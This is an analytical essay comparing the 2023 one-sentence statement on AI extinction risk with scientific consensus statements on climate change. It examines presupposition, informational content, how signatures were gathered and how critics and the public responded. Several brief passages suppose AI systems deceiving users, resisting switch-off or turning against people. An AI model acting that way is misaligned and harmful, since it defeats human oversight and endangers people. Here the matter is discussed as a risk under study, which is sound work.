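# What the 2023 AI Extinction Statement Says, Compared with Scientific Statements on Climate Change

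## Assertions, recommendations and what experts can agree on

In May 2023 hundreds of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, an American nonprofit, wanted to encourage discussion of AI's most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

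On 7 June 2005 the national science academies of eleven countries released a joint statement on climate change. The American Meteorological Society endorsed it within a month, in its *Endorsement of the 'Joint Academies' Statement* (2005). The academies thought it likely that "most of the warming in recent decades can be attributed to human activities". They relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which had found in 2001 that rising greenhouse gas concentrations had likely caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. That finding reappears in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007).

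The academies' 2005 statement describes something that had already happened. It gives a rough quantity (most), a period (recent decades), a cause (human activities) and a degree of confidence (likely), and it could turn out to be wrong on any of them. The 2023 statement makes a recommendation. It ranks problems and gives no quantity, period or degree of confidence. A computer scientist's signature on it therefore shows more about what that person wants governments to care about than about what he or she expects to happen, whereas an academy's signature on the 2005 text shows what the academy believed about the climate.

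### Propositions and what people do with them

A proposition is the content of a sentence that is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions treats them as objects of belief that people can share. For example, a Pole and a Scot with no common language can both believe that there is beer in the fridge, and if there is none, they are both wrong about the same thing.

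To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* uses the example of beer in a fridge to distinguish assertion from other speech acts and attitudes. A speaker who says "There is beer in the fridge" normally makes an assertion. Another speaker might ask whether there is a beer in the fridge, wish there were one, or order someone to put one there. If the fridge has no beer in it, only the speaker who made the assertion is wrong. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce insisted that a proposition is distinct from what people do with it, since they can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition. The German logician Gottlob Frege added that a proposition can be part of an assertion without itself being asserted. Someone who asserts that if it is raining there will be umbrella salesmen in the street has not asserted that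 it is raining.

A recommendation is a statement that something should be done, such as "You should put some beer in the fridge." It has the grammar of an assertion, and some philosophers hold that sentences with "should" are true or false like any others. Whether or not those philosophers are right, looking in the fridge will not settle whether the advice was good.

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Someone who says "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" presupposes that Martha drank it. The usual test is whether the presupposition remains when the sentence is denied. "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew" still suggests that she drank it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) extends the test to questions, conditionals and sentences with "maybe", where presuppositions also tend to remain. A speaker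 can cancel the presupposition of a denial by adding a reason ("She doesn't regret drinking it, she never touched the stuff"), but can't sensibly claim that Martha regrets drinking the beer and that she never drank it.

The test works on the 2023 statement too. Someone who argues that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority still sounds as if they accept that the risk exists. An opponent can cancel this implication by adding that there is no such risk, but a signatory cannot. Everyone who signed sincerely therefore accepted that there is some risk, though the statement does not specify how large. Speakers tend to presuppose what they expect nobody to contest, and a listener who disagrees has to interrupt the conversation to say so. This makes it easy for people to agree on a presupposition without examining it closely.

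### Why facts alone do not yield "should"

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. The step needs explaining because in a valid deductive argument, nobody can accept the premises and reject the conclusion without self-contradiction. Suppose that rain is 70% likely this afternoon and that people without umbrellas get wet in the rain. A woman can accept both facts and still deny that she should take an umbrella, perhaps because she likes rain or hates carrying things. The argument needs a further premise, that she should avoid getting wet when doing so takes little effort, and weather data can't establish that premise.

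The best-known exception philosophers have proposed comes from John Searle, who argued in 1964 that if Jones has said the words "I promise to pay you five dollars" then, with some further steps, it follows that Jones ought to pay. The common reply is that the practice of promising includes a rule that people should keep their promises, so the supposed fact already contains a value. Even if Searle was right, his argument depends on somebody having taken on an obligation, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be in an argument about global priorities.

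Recommendations still depend partly on evidence. A case for the 2023 statement might have three premises: AI has some probability of killing everyone, people can lower that probability with bearable sacrifices, and the reduction is worth more than anything else the same effort could achieve. The last premise is largely about values, but the first two are factual, and if either is false, the recommendation loses its support. People can therefore use evidence to argue rationally about the recommendation.

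Readers cannot tell from a signature which premises the signatory had in mind. One signatory might put the probability of extinction from AI at one in a thousand and give great weight to future generations, while another might put it at one in five and care only about people now alive. The academies also made recommendations, including a call for prompt action, but they stated their factual findings separately, so a reader could accept the findings and disagree with the recommendations.

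### How much a claim rules out

One claim is stronger than another if there are more ways it could be false, so making it carries a greater risk of being wrong. "The Earth has warmed" is false if the Earth has cooled or stayed at the same temperature. "The Earth has warmed and human activity caused most of it" is false in those cases and also if the sun or the oceans caused most of the warming.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the Austrian-born philosopher of science held that the more informative a theory is, the less probable it is and the easier it is to test. He concluded that scientists should seek improbable theories, so long as those theories survive their tests. Einstein's theory impressed him because it implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which most physicists of the day would have thought very unlikely and which observers could check.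 He was not impressed by psychoanalysis, because he could think of no human behaviour that would contradict it.

The logicians Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel turned the idea into a measure. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, defined the content of a sentence as

content = 1 − probability

and illustrated their theory with a census of a village that has three inhabitants. The census-taker records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant can come out in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. Treat all of them as equally probable. "The first inhabitant is female" fits 32 results, which gives it a probability of 0.5 and a content of 0.5. "The first inhabitant is a young man and the second is a young woman" fits only 4 and rules out the other 60. Its probability is 4/64, or about 0.06,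 and its content about 0.94. A sentence that rules out a single result has a content of less than 0.02, and a sentence that is true by logic alone has none.

The formula uses the probability a sentence has before any evidence comes in, so high content doesn't mean that a claim is doubtful now. Before any measurements, the climate could have behaved in many ways for many reasons. The academies' sentence excluded most of these possibilities, and the evidence later made the sentence likely.

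A well-known oddity of the measure is that a self-contradictory sentence, which has a probability of 0, gets the maximum content, 1. This did not trouble Carnap and Bar-Hillel, who remarked that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi considered it a paradox and built a rival theory to remove it, but according to Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, the theory does not succeed. The oddity does not affect comparisons of consistent sentences.

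If one sentence implies another, it has at least as much content, because a person who asserts it asserts everything in the other and possibly more. Anyone who accepts the stronger sentence must, to be consistent, accept the weaker one too. Replacing a claim in an open letter or survey with a weaker one that it implies can therefore only add people who agree, or leave their number unchanged.

### Ten imaginary experts

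Suppose ten experts each estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose also that there is a right answer, so "the chance is at least 5%" is either true or false, and that each expert accepts every claim that fits their own estimate. Calculating a claim's content requires a starting probability for that claim. The simplest choice is to treat all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives "at least 5%" a probability of 0.95 and a content of 0.05.

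| Claim about the chance of extinction | Experts who accept it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 10 | 0 |
| At least 1% | 7 | 0.01 |
| At least 5% | 5 | 0.05 |
| At least 10% | 3 | 0.10 |
| Between 4% and 6% | 2 | 0.98 |

The even spread is arbitrary. For someone who started out thinking large chances very improbable, "at least 10%" would have a much higher content. But no choice of spread can reverse the order of the four claims from "above zero" to "at least 10%", because each implies the ones before it.

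All ten experts agree that the chance is above zero, but their estimates range from one in ten thousand to one in two, a 5,000-fold difference. A journalist could also report the average, about 9.4%, as the experts' view, although seven of the ten gave a lower figure and the median is 3.5%.

If the same ten experts were asked to sign a recommendation like the 2023 statement, almost any number of them could sign. The expert who put the chance at 0.01% might multiply it by eight billion people, get 800,000 expected deaths, and sign. The expert who put it at 50% might refuse because they think no policy now on offer would help. Unlike answers to the question "Is the chance at least 5%?", the signatures would not separate the experts with higher estimates from those with lower ones.

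### What a scientific consensus needs

A scientific consensus is wide agreement among the relevant experts on a stated proposition, reached through evidence they share and have criticised. The ten experts widely agree on a stated proposition, "above zero", though it is a very weak one. They have a consensus only if they reached that agreement by sharing and criticising evidence; matching private hunches would not be enough. Experts can also agree on a recommendation, but that agreement is partly about values, and skill in building AI systems gives nobody special authority over those.

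Popper compared scientists' decision to stop testing and accept an observation to a jury's verdict. Jurors reach a verdict by agreement, under rules, but their agreement does not make it true, so a court can later quash it. Philosophers differ on how far agreement among experts is evidence of truth. A jury also needs a definite question to answer, so twelve people who all feel that something bad happened have not yet reached a verdict.

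Even a definite claim about extinction is hard to test. Popper expected claims to become easier to test as they became more informative, but that helps little with the probability of an event that can happen only once. Humanity's survival through this century would not refute the claim that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, and nobody could check the forecast after an extinction. The evidence has to come from claims that can be tested now, such as claims about what AI systems do when people try to switch them off.

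Four questions help to establish what the signatories of a text have agreed on.

1. What does it assert? This includes whatever the signatories take for granted, which is easy to miss.
2. What does it recommend, and does it give the factual premises separately?
3. What evidence would show it false? If no observation could, the experts' agreement cannot have come from testing it.
4. Who could sign it while disagreeing about the facts? If an expert at 0.01% and an expert at 50% can both sign in good conscience, their signatures reveal very little about the size of the risk.

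## The one-sentence statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." A 78-word preamble above it on the Center's website explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share that concern.

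Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that thirty of the forty researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, and each believes that almost nobody else does. A secret ballot reported only to the head of department would tell the other thirty-nine nothing, but a public list of the thirty names would make the worry common knowledge, because each researcher could read it and know that the others had read it too.

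### Who wrote it and how the Center collected names

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that he had initiated the statement. He also said that for most of his time in the field, the risk of extinction was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent out a week after the statement was published, named the Center as the author. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed a statement and the Center drafted it. Krueger did not claim in his testimony that the one-sentence form was his idea, though people often credit him with it.

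In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, later described how he collected the signatures. He had a sense of who would sign with no friends on the list, who would need two or three, and who would need seven. He approached people in that order over about a month, and he thought that emailing everybody at once would have failed completely.

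A made-up example shows how much the order can matter. Three of ten researchers will sign alone, four will sign once they see three names, and the last three will sign once they see seven. If the organiser asks all ten on the same morning and wants an answer by noon, only three sign, but if the organiser asks them in that order, all ten sign with the same opinions about AI.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, is consistent with this. It reports that the Center first shared the text with a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

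More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. None of this suggests they were insincere, and if Krueger is right about the taboo, some may have believed the statement for years. But some people signed partly because others had, so the signatures are not independent judgements. The list also doesn't show what share of AI researchers agreed, because it doesn't record who declined or who was never asked. The Center's website sorts the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

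### Why it is so short

Hendrycks told Roose that the Center "didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. He also told Fortune magazine that with a longer statement "people might object to small details", as Meyer reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) says the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

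The sentence has no probability in it because signatories might have objected to one, not because it would have diluted the message for readers. A short sentence can make a very strong claim. "AI will probably kill everyone by 2040" has seven words and includes a probability, an outcome and a date. If the Center had added "which is at least 1%" after "AI", the sentence would have had 27 words, still few enough for any newspaper to print in full, and readers would have lost nothing. But some of the signatories would probably have dropped out, and others would have wanted to know where the 1% came from.

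Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was a big draw for Sam Altman of OpenAI and for Anthropic's leaders, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options. Altman had complained that a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause lacked technical nuance, and he then signed a sentence with no technical content. But in the same month that he signed it, he told the US Senate that governments should regulate AI, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. He was therefore willing to back specific policies, at least ones he had chosen. Hendrycks hoped that the statement would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

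### Reading it phrase by phrase

**Mitigating** a risk means making the bad outcome less likely or less bad. Extinction has no milder version, so here it can only mean making it less likely, and a fall from 10% to 9.9% would count. The statement doesn't specify a method, a cost, or who should do the work, which could fall to governments, companies or the United Nations. Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Krueger told the Canadian committee that one way to stop the race to superintelligent AI would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Both proposals would mitigate the risk, but supporters of one might consider the other reckless.

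The phrase "the risk of extinction" gives no probability or date, so it covers both a one-in-a-million chance over the next five centuries and an even chance by 2035. It also doesn't specify whose extinction, though everyone seems to have taken it to mean ours. But "extinction" is a strict term, because it means that every human dies. Expecting AI to cause wars and famines that a billion people survive is therefore not enough to count as believing in a risk of extinction. The Center could have written "catastrophe", which would have been easier to accept.

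The phrase "from AI" specifies neither the mechanism nor the kind of AI. An autonomous system might turn against people, or a terrorist might use an obedient system to design a pathogen. AI in military command systems might also help start a nuclear war, and it is unclear whether the resulting deaths would come "from AI" or from nuclear war, which the sentence lists separately. The sentence that people signed does not mention advanced AI, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specified "advanced, future AI systems" and the preamble refers to "advanced AI". The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble without the word "advanced".

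**"A global priority."** A government can have twenty priorities, and "a" priority need only be one of them. Krueger wants much more than that. He told the committee that the issue should be every nation's number one foreign policy priority. "Global" could mean that all countries should cooperate, or only that the problem matters everywhere. The phrase doesn't indicate what governments should stop doing to free up money and attention, which is usually the hard part of setting priorities.

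The word **"alongside"** can join unequal things, as when a hospital treats heart attacks alongside broken wrists. But a reader who sees extinction from AI next to nuclear war may well conclude that they are about equally dangerous, and the Center encouraged that conclusion. Its press release headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the text Hendrycks called for "the same level of effort" as the world had devoted to nuclear risks. Someone could accept his call for equal effort while thinking nuclear war far more likely.

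### The missing comparison with climate change

The sentence names pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called climate change "notable in its absence" and added that reducing the risk of extinction from anything should be a global priority. The Center gave no reason for the omission in its preamble or press release. The signatories included the climate scientist Alan Robock and the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

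Supporters of the statement argued in online forums about the omission of climate change. Some defended it by saying that climate change is much less likely than nuclear war or a pandemic to kill everyone. That defence is weak, because the sentence uses "such as" to introduce pandemics and nuclear war as examples of "societal-scale" risks, and climate change is clearly another. Others argued that naming climate change would put off some people on the right, and that some on the left would think the comparison belittled the climate problem. A third group thought the omission was the statement's biggest mistake, because it made concern about AI look like a rival to concern about the climate. One commenter pointed out that nobody had tested which effect was larger.

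Leaving out a comparison makes the sentence's claim weaker, so logically, anyone willing to sign it with the comparison should also be willing to sign it without. However, some people may decline to sign a petition because of what an omission seems to signal, so a weaker claim can still lose signatories.

### What the sentence takes for granted

Someone who denies the statement still assumes that there is a risk of extinction from AI, and the other tests for a presupposition give the same result. A minister who asks "Should mitigating the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority?" also assumes the risk exists, as does an official who replies "Maybe it should." If the Center had written "There is a risk that AI will cause human extinction", it would have asserted the risk, and an opponent could have rejected it by denying the sentence.

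The word "the" in "the risk of extinction from AI" presents the risk as something the reader already knows about, as it does in "the hole in the roof". "Other", in "other societal-scale risks", presupposes that extinction from AI belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can therefore debate how much priority the risk deserves for some time before anyone asks whether it exists.

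Published reactions followed this pattern. On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that they were "not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority", though they allowed that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. They rejected the statement's recommendation but not its presupposition that the risk exists. Meyer did question whether the risk existed, but to do so he had to put "risk of extinction from A.I." in quotation marks and comment on it separately, saying that maybe it existed but he remained sceptical.

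A signatory can also overlook a presupposition. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and later explained that he had focused on the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

### How far apart two signatories can be

Because the phrases are so flexible, people can sign with quite different beliefs in mind. Four readings seem natural.

- **The chance is not zero and deserves some work.** This requires only that the risk exists and that somebody can do something useful about it.
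- **The chance may be small, but the loss would be so large that it justifies serious spending.** A signatory who holds this view relies on multiplying the two.
- **AI deserves about as much effort as nuclear war does.** Hendrycks said this in the press release. It depends on how much good the effort would do, so it doesn't require the two dangers to be equal.
- **The danger from AI matches the danger from nuclear war.** This is a factual claim about two risks, and it could be false even if both deserve a great deal of work.

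Anyone who holds one of the last three views will normally accept the first too, so only the first can safely be attributed to all the signatories.

The second reading multiplies probability by deaths, as the imaginary expert at 0.01% did. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Expected deaths are an average over possibilities. At 0.1%, there is one chance in 1,000 that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does. A pandemic with a 10% chance of killing 80 million people would also have 8 million expected deaths, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can sensibly place AI alongside it. Someone who puts it at 10% might find "alongside" far too mild but still sign the statement.

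Priorities also depend on what can be done and how much it would cost. Suppose a $40 billion programme would halve the chance of extinction, whatever that chance is.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 40,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 4 million | $10,000 |
| 10% | 800 million | 400 million | $100 |

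A government willing to pay $2 million to prevent a death would fund the programme in all three cases, even though the estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the programme halves the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might think the programme would lower it only to 9.95%. That would prevent 4 million expected deaths, the same number as for someone who starts at 0.1% and expects the programme to halve it.

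People who care about future generations will say that this reasoning understates the loss, because extinction also prevents every later life. Others distrust it when the probabilities are tiny. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in ten million, yet the cost per death prevented would be $1 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. A sceptic may reasonably refuse to spend $40 billion based on an estimate with so little evidence.

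### The objection about urgency

Lazar, a philosopher, wrote his criticism with Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI. They took "global priorities" to mean humanity's most important and urgent problems. They argued that extinction from AI didn't qualify, because the world was still in a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun.

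They then argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. If the signatories instead believed the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, the harms AI was already causing should come first. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held the second view. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future risks if it would not do the hard work on present ones.

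They thought "from AI" implied a rogue machine, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage sooner and with less advanced technology. They also argued that the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power included the executives who had signed the statement, and that the regulations those executives proposed might entrench their position.

A technologist who supported the statement published a reply within days. He argued that inequality and concentrated power are bad, but that people can recover from them and can't recover from extinction. He also argued that a company that closed its data centres would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor, so governments needed to reach an agreement. He pointed out that extinction caused by malicious people is still extinction, and that the signatories took that risk seriously.

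The Center for AI Safety used its newsletter to answer the worry about present harms. It listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation among the risks that need attention, and argued that some remedies would help with several of them. For example, if developers were legally liable for the harm their systems cause, they would have reason to prevent both copyright infringement and the creation of chemical weapons.

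The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose dangerous systems are twenty years away and reliable ways of controlling them would take fifteen to twenty-five years to develop. Data centres could stay open for now, but the research would need to start immediately. Hendrycks made a similar point when he observed that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The point about companies is also reasonable up to a point, though it would be more convincing from an executive who was publicly pressing for all of them to stop together.

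The critics were right that "priority" means nothing until somebody names what comes second. They and the Center agreed that present and future harms both deserve attention but disagreed about which should come first, and the statement doesn't rank them. It also doesn't give a date, so Lazar and colleagues had to guess when the signatories expected the danger, and the technologist had to answer with forecasts that some signatories had made elsewhere.

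### The objection about the missing pathway

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, criticised the statement for not specifying how AI could cause extinction. Readers had to supply the cause themselves. In online discussions, they brought up engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons, but also faked videos, biased algorithms and AI leaving people with nothing to do.

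Some supporters welcomed this variety. One described the statement as the minimum that all the signatories could be sure was a problem. Even the milder worries could contribute to extinction, since faked videos might help an AI system manipulate people and mass unemployment might leave a society too weak to resist one. Another participant objected that words have meanings, and that someone worried about biased algorithms is not worried about extinction from AI. The objection seems right, because any readers who agreed because they were thinking about hiring software did not agree with what the statement says.

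In reply, one commenter argued that the statement had to say little to get such an impressive list of names, because the more a statement contains, the more likely it is that someone the organisers want will disagree with part of it. The commenter had helped run an earlier petition asking the New York Times not to reveal a blogger's real name, and reported that more prominent people had signed it because the wording was conservative.

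Suppose one signatory puts the chance of extinction at 3% from an engineered pathogen and 1% from an autonomous system, while another reverses these figures. If the two routes don't overlap, both signatories put the total at 4%. A sentence that named either route as the main danger would lose one of them, but both can sign a sentence about the risk of extinction "from AI".

This explains why the pathway is missing, but it does not answer Cristianini's complaint, which was about what readers need. A better answer is that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the route. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which move will do it. But that confidence rests on a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and there is no comparable record of contests between humanity and a more capable machine. Without one, people who want to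 check the claim need a proposed mechanism, so that they can investigate each step. They can ask, for instance, whether a system could obtain the materials for a pathogen, or whether its operators would notice that it was trying.

One participant in the discussions suggested that the Center instead list the ways AI might cause a catastrophe and ask the same famous signatories to rate the probability of each. The results would have been harder to summarize in a headline, and some signatories might have declined to give ratings.

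## What signatories, refusers and the press took it to mean

Two days after the Center for AI Safety published the statement, Schneier, one of its signatories, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which deserved serious attention but not panic, and he had taken the statement to mean this. The headlines surprised him. When he agreed to sign, he was thinking of a recent conference talk in which he had listed AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology among the technologies that could have catastrophic consequences for society. He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

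Schneier signed the statement in good faith, although it takes the risk of extinction for granted and he did not believe in that risk. A signature shows what someone believes only if that person read the text closely. It is therefore not safe to assume that every signatory accepts even the weakest reading of the statement, that the chance of extinction is above zero.

Schneier may have meant only that the risk of extinction is too small to worry about, as a doctor usually does when telling a patient that a vaccine poses no risk. If he would put the chance of extinction at one in a million, he does accept the presupposition, strictly speaking. But he would still have signed because of catastrophes that people survive, not because of extinction. Removing the words "of extinction" would have made the sentence match what he thought he was signing.

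Bruce Schneier's earlier writing reflected his beliefs better than his signature did. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" and that he thought fear of it mostly reflected our own society. He expected any new security risks to become visible long before they arrived.

### How typical Schneier was

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, read the sentence similarly. Tang said it compared "the abuses of AI" with pandemics and nuclear proliferation, put all three at a similar level of risk, and placed climate above them. The sentence does not mention abuses or climate. On another occasion, Tang argued that focusing too much on one kind of extinction does not help people coordinate, and that a society better at coordinating would avert extinction "as a side effect".

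Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told NPR (2023) that AI had progressed too fast for anyone to have calculated the threats, from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe.

Other signatories meant something much more dramatic. The philosopher Simon Goldstein told the Australian magazine Information Age that he agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that technologists were creating "a new form of life" that might replace humans as the dominant one. He wanted regulators to watch for abilities such as hacking computers and deliberately deceiving users. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, later compared building such machines to creating a smarter competitor to humanity.

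These people chose to explain themselves, so their accounts can't show how common Schneier's view was. Even if a quarter of the signatories privately agreed with him, a journalist who picked ten at random would have about a one in eighteen chance of finding that all ten affirmed the risk, and journalists tend to call people with strong views. Retractions are also embarrassing, so others may have noticed the same mistake and kept quiet. But many signatories worked on AI for a living, and probably few of them overlooked the word "extinction", so Schneier's denial was probably rare. Reading the sentence mainly as a comparison was probably more common, since Tang did it too.

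### Where a figure of 2% came from

Probabilities can also lose their meaning as people repeat them, even though they look more informative than signatures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. This described how much he values knowledge, but some readers took it as his forecast. He became known in early 2023 for putting the risk at 2%, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low.

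A few months before the statement, Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that his probability depended on how people phrased the question, and he gave three different answers.

- **An existential catastrophe this century from any cause.** He put this far above 2%, and had done so even before AI, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems.
- **A catastrophe in which AI is involved somehow.** If a catastrophe happens, he expects AI to have played some part, because he expects it to be woven into everything people do.
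- **Extinction in which the race to build generative AI plays "a central causal role".** He put this at around 2%, and gave a similar or higher chance that the race would play a central role in saving humanity.

Later that month Astral Codex Ten (2023), Scott Alexander's blog, listed his estimate as 2%, without the phrase about a central causal role. The same list put the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, at over 90%.

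The 2023 statement covers the risk of extinction "from AI", which could mean that AI is the main cause or only that it contributes, so two people with the same expectations could give very different probabilities for that risk. Someone with Aaronson's views could also sign the statement and still favour, as he did, further AI research with "extreme caution".

### Whether anyone could disagree

The statement suited very different people, but it had enough content for several well-informed people to reject it. Nello Cristianini objected to what it left out. He complained that it gave no pathway to extinction, and later wrote in Gizmodo that it left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing they could do about it.

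Within about a week of the statement, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. He did see risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentrated power, but he expected AI to contribute massively to society overall. He also cited Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share the worry about extinction. Ng said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind because he respected Hinton and Bengio, and he arranged to talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

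The word "meaningful" makes it unclear what Ng disputes. He and a signatory might both put the chance at 0.01%, which Ng might consider negligible and the signatory intolerable. They would then disagree only about how much a small chance of an enormous loss should matter.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, was blunter. He had not signed by the day of publication, and the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had. The BBC's report on the statement, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, quoted him as saying that AI researchers' most common reaction to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". Silicon UK shows that he posted this on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement, so he was not responding to it. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor,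 2023) is a better guide to his view. It reported two weeks after the statement that LeCun called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", which seems to be a disagreement about more than values.

Tim Miller, an AI researcher at the University of Melbourne, told Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, since all of those could happen tomorrow or were already happening. He called the idea of a superintelligent AI that decides to destroy humanity "speculative". Like Tang, he mentioned climate change, which the statement does not mention.

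Some critics focused more on the signatories' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Self-interest might be a good reason to distrust the executives who signed, but the statement could still be true.

So the statement had enough content for LeCun to think its presupposition absurd and for Miller to reject its comparison. But that is a low standard, because a claim that could be false may still tell people little, as with "There is some chance of rain this year."

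### What the American public thought

On 2 and 3 June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the exact sentence to 2,407 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To correct for differences between Prolific's users and the population as a whole, the researchers estimated how answers varied with characteristics such as age, income, education and party, then weighted the estimates by how many Americans had each combination of characteristics.

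An estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them still supported it.

The researchers also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. Since 26% disagreed with the statement, at least half of those who disagreed thought there was some chance of extinction.

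In April the same organisation had offered verbal options instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have changed so much in seven weeks, especially as people's daily worry about AI barely moved, so the answer options probably explain most of the difference. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% may reasonably choose "not at all likely", and someone who has never thought about it may pick a number that sounds moderate. The researchers cautioned that the answers could depend heavily on how they asked the question.

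People who agreed with the sentence weren't necessarily very alarmed, either. In June, 68% of respondents worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI, argues that talking to people directly about extinction will not build the movement its supporters want.

To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason, with some comments counted under several reasons. The last column of the table matches each reason to the statement's wording.

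| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "Global priority" and "alongside" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The presupposed risk |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A date, which the sentence does not give |
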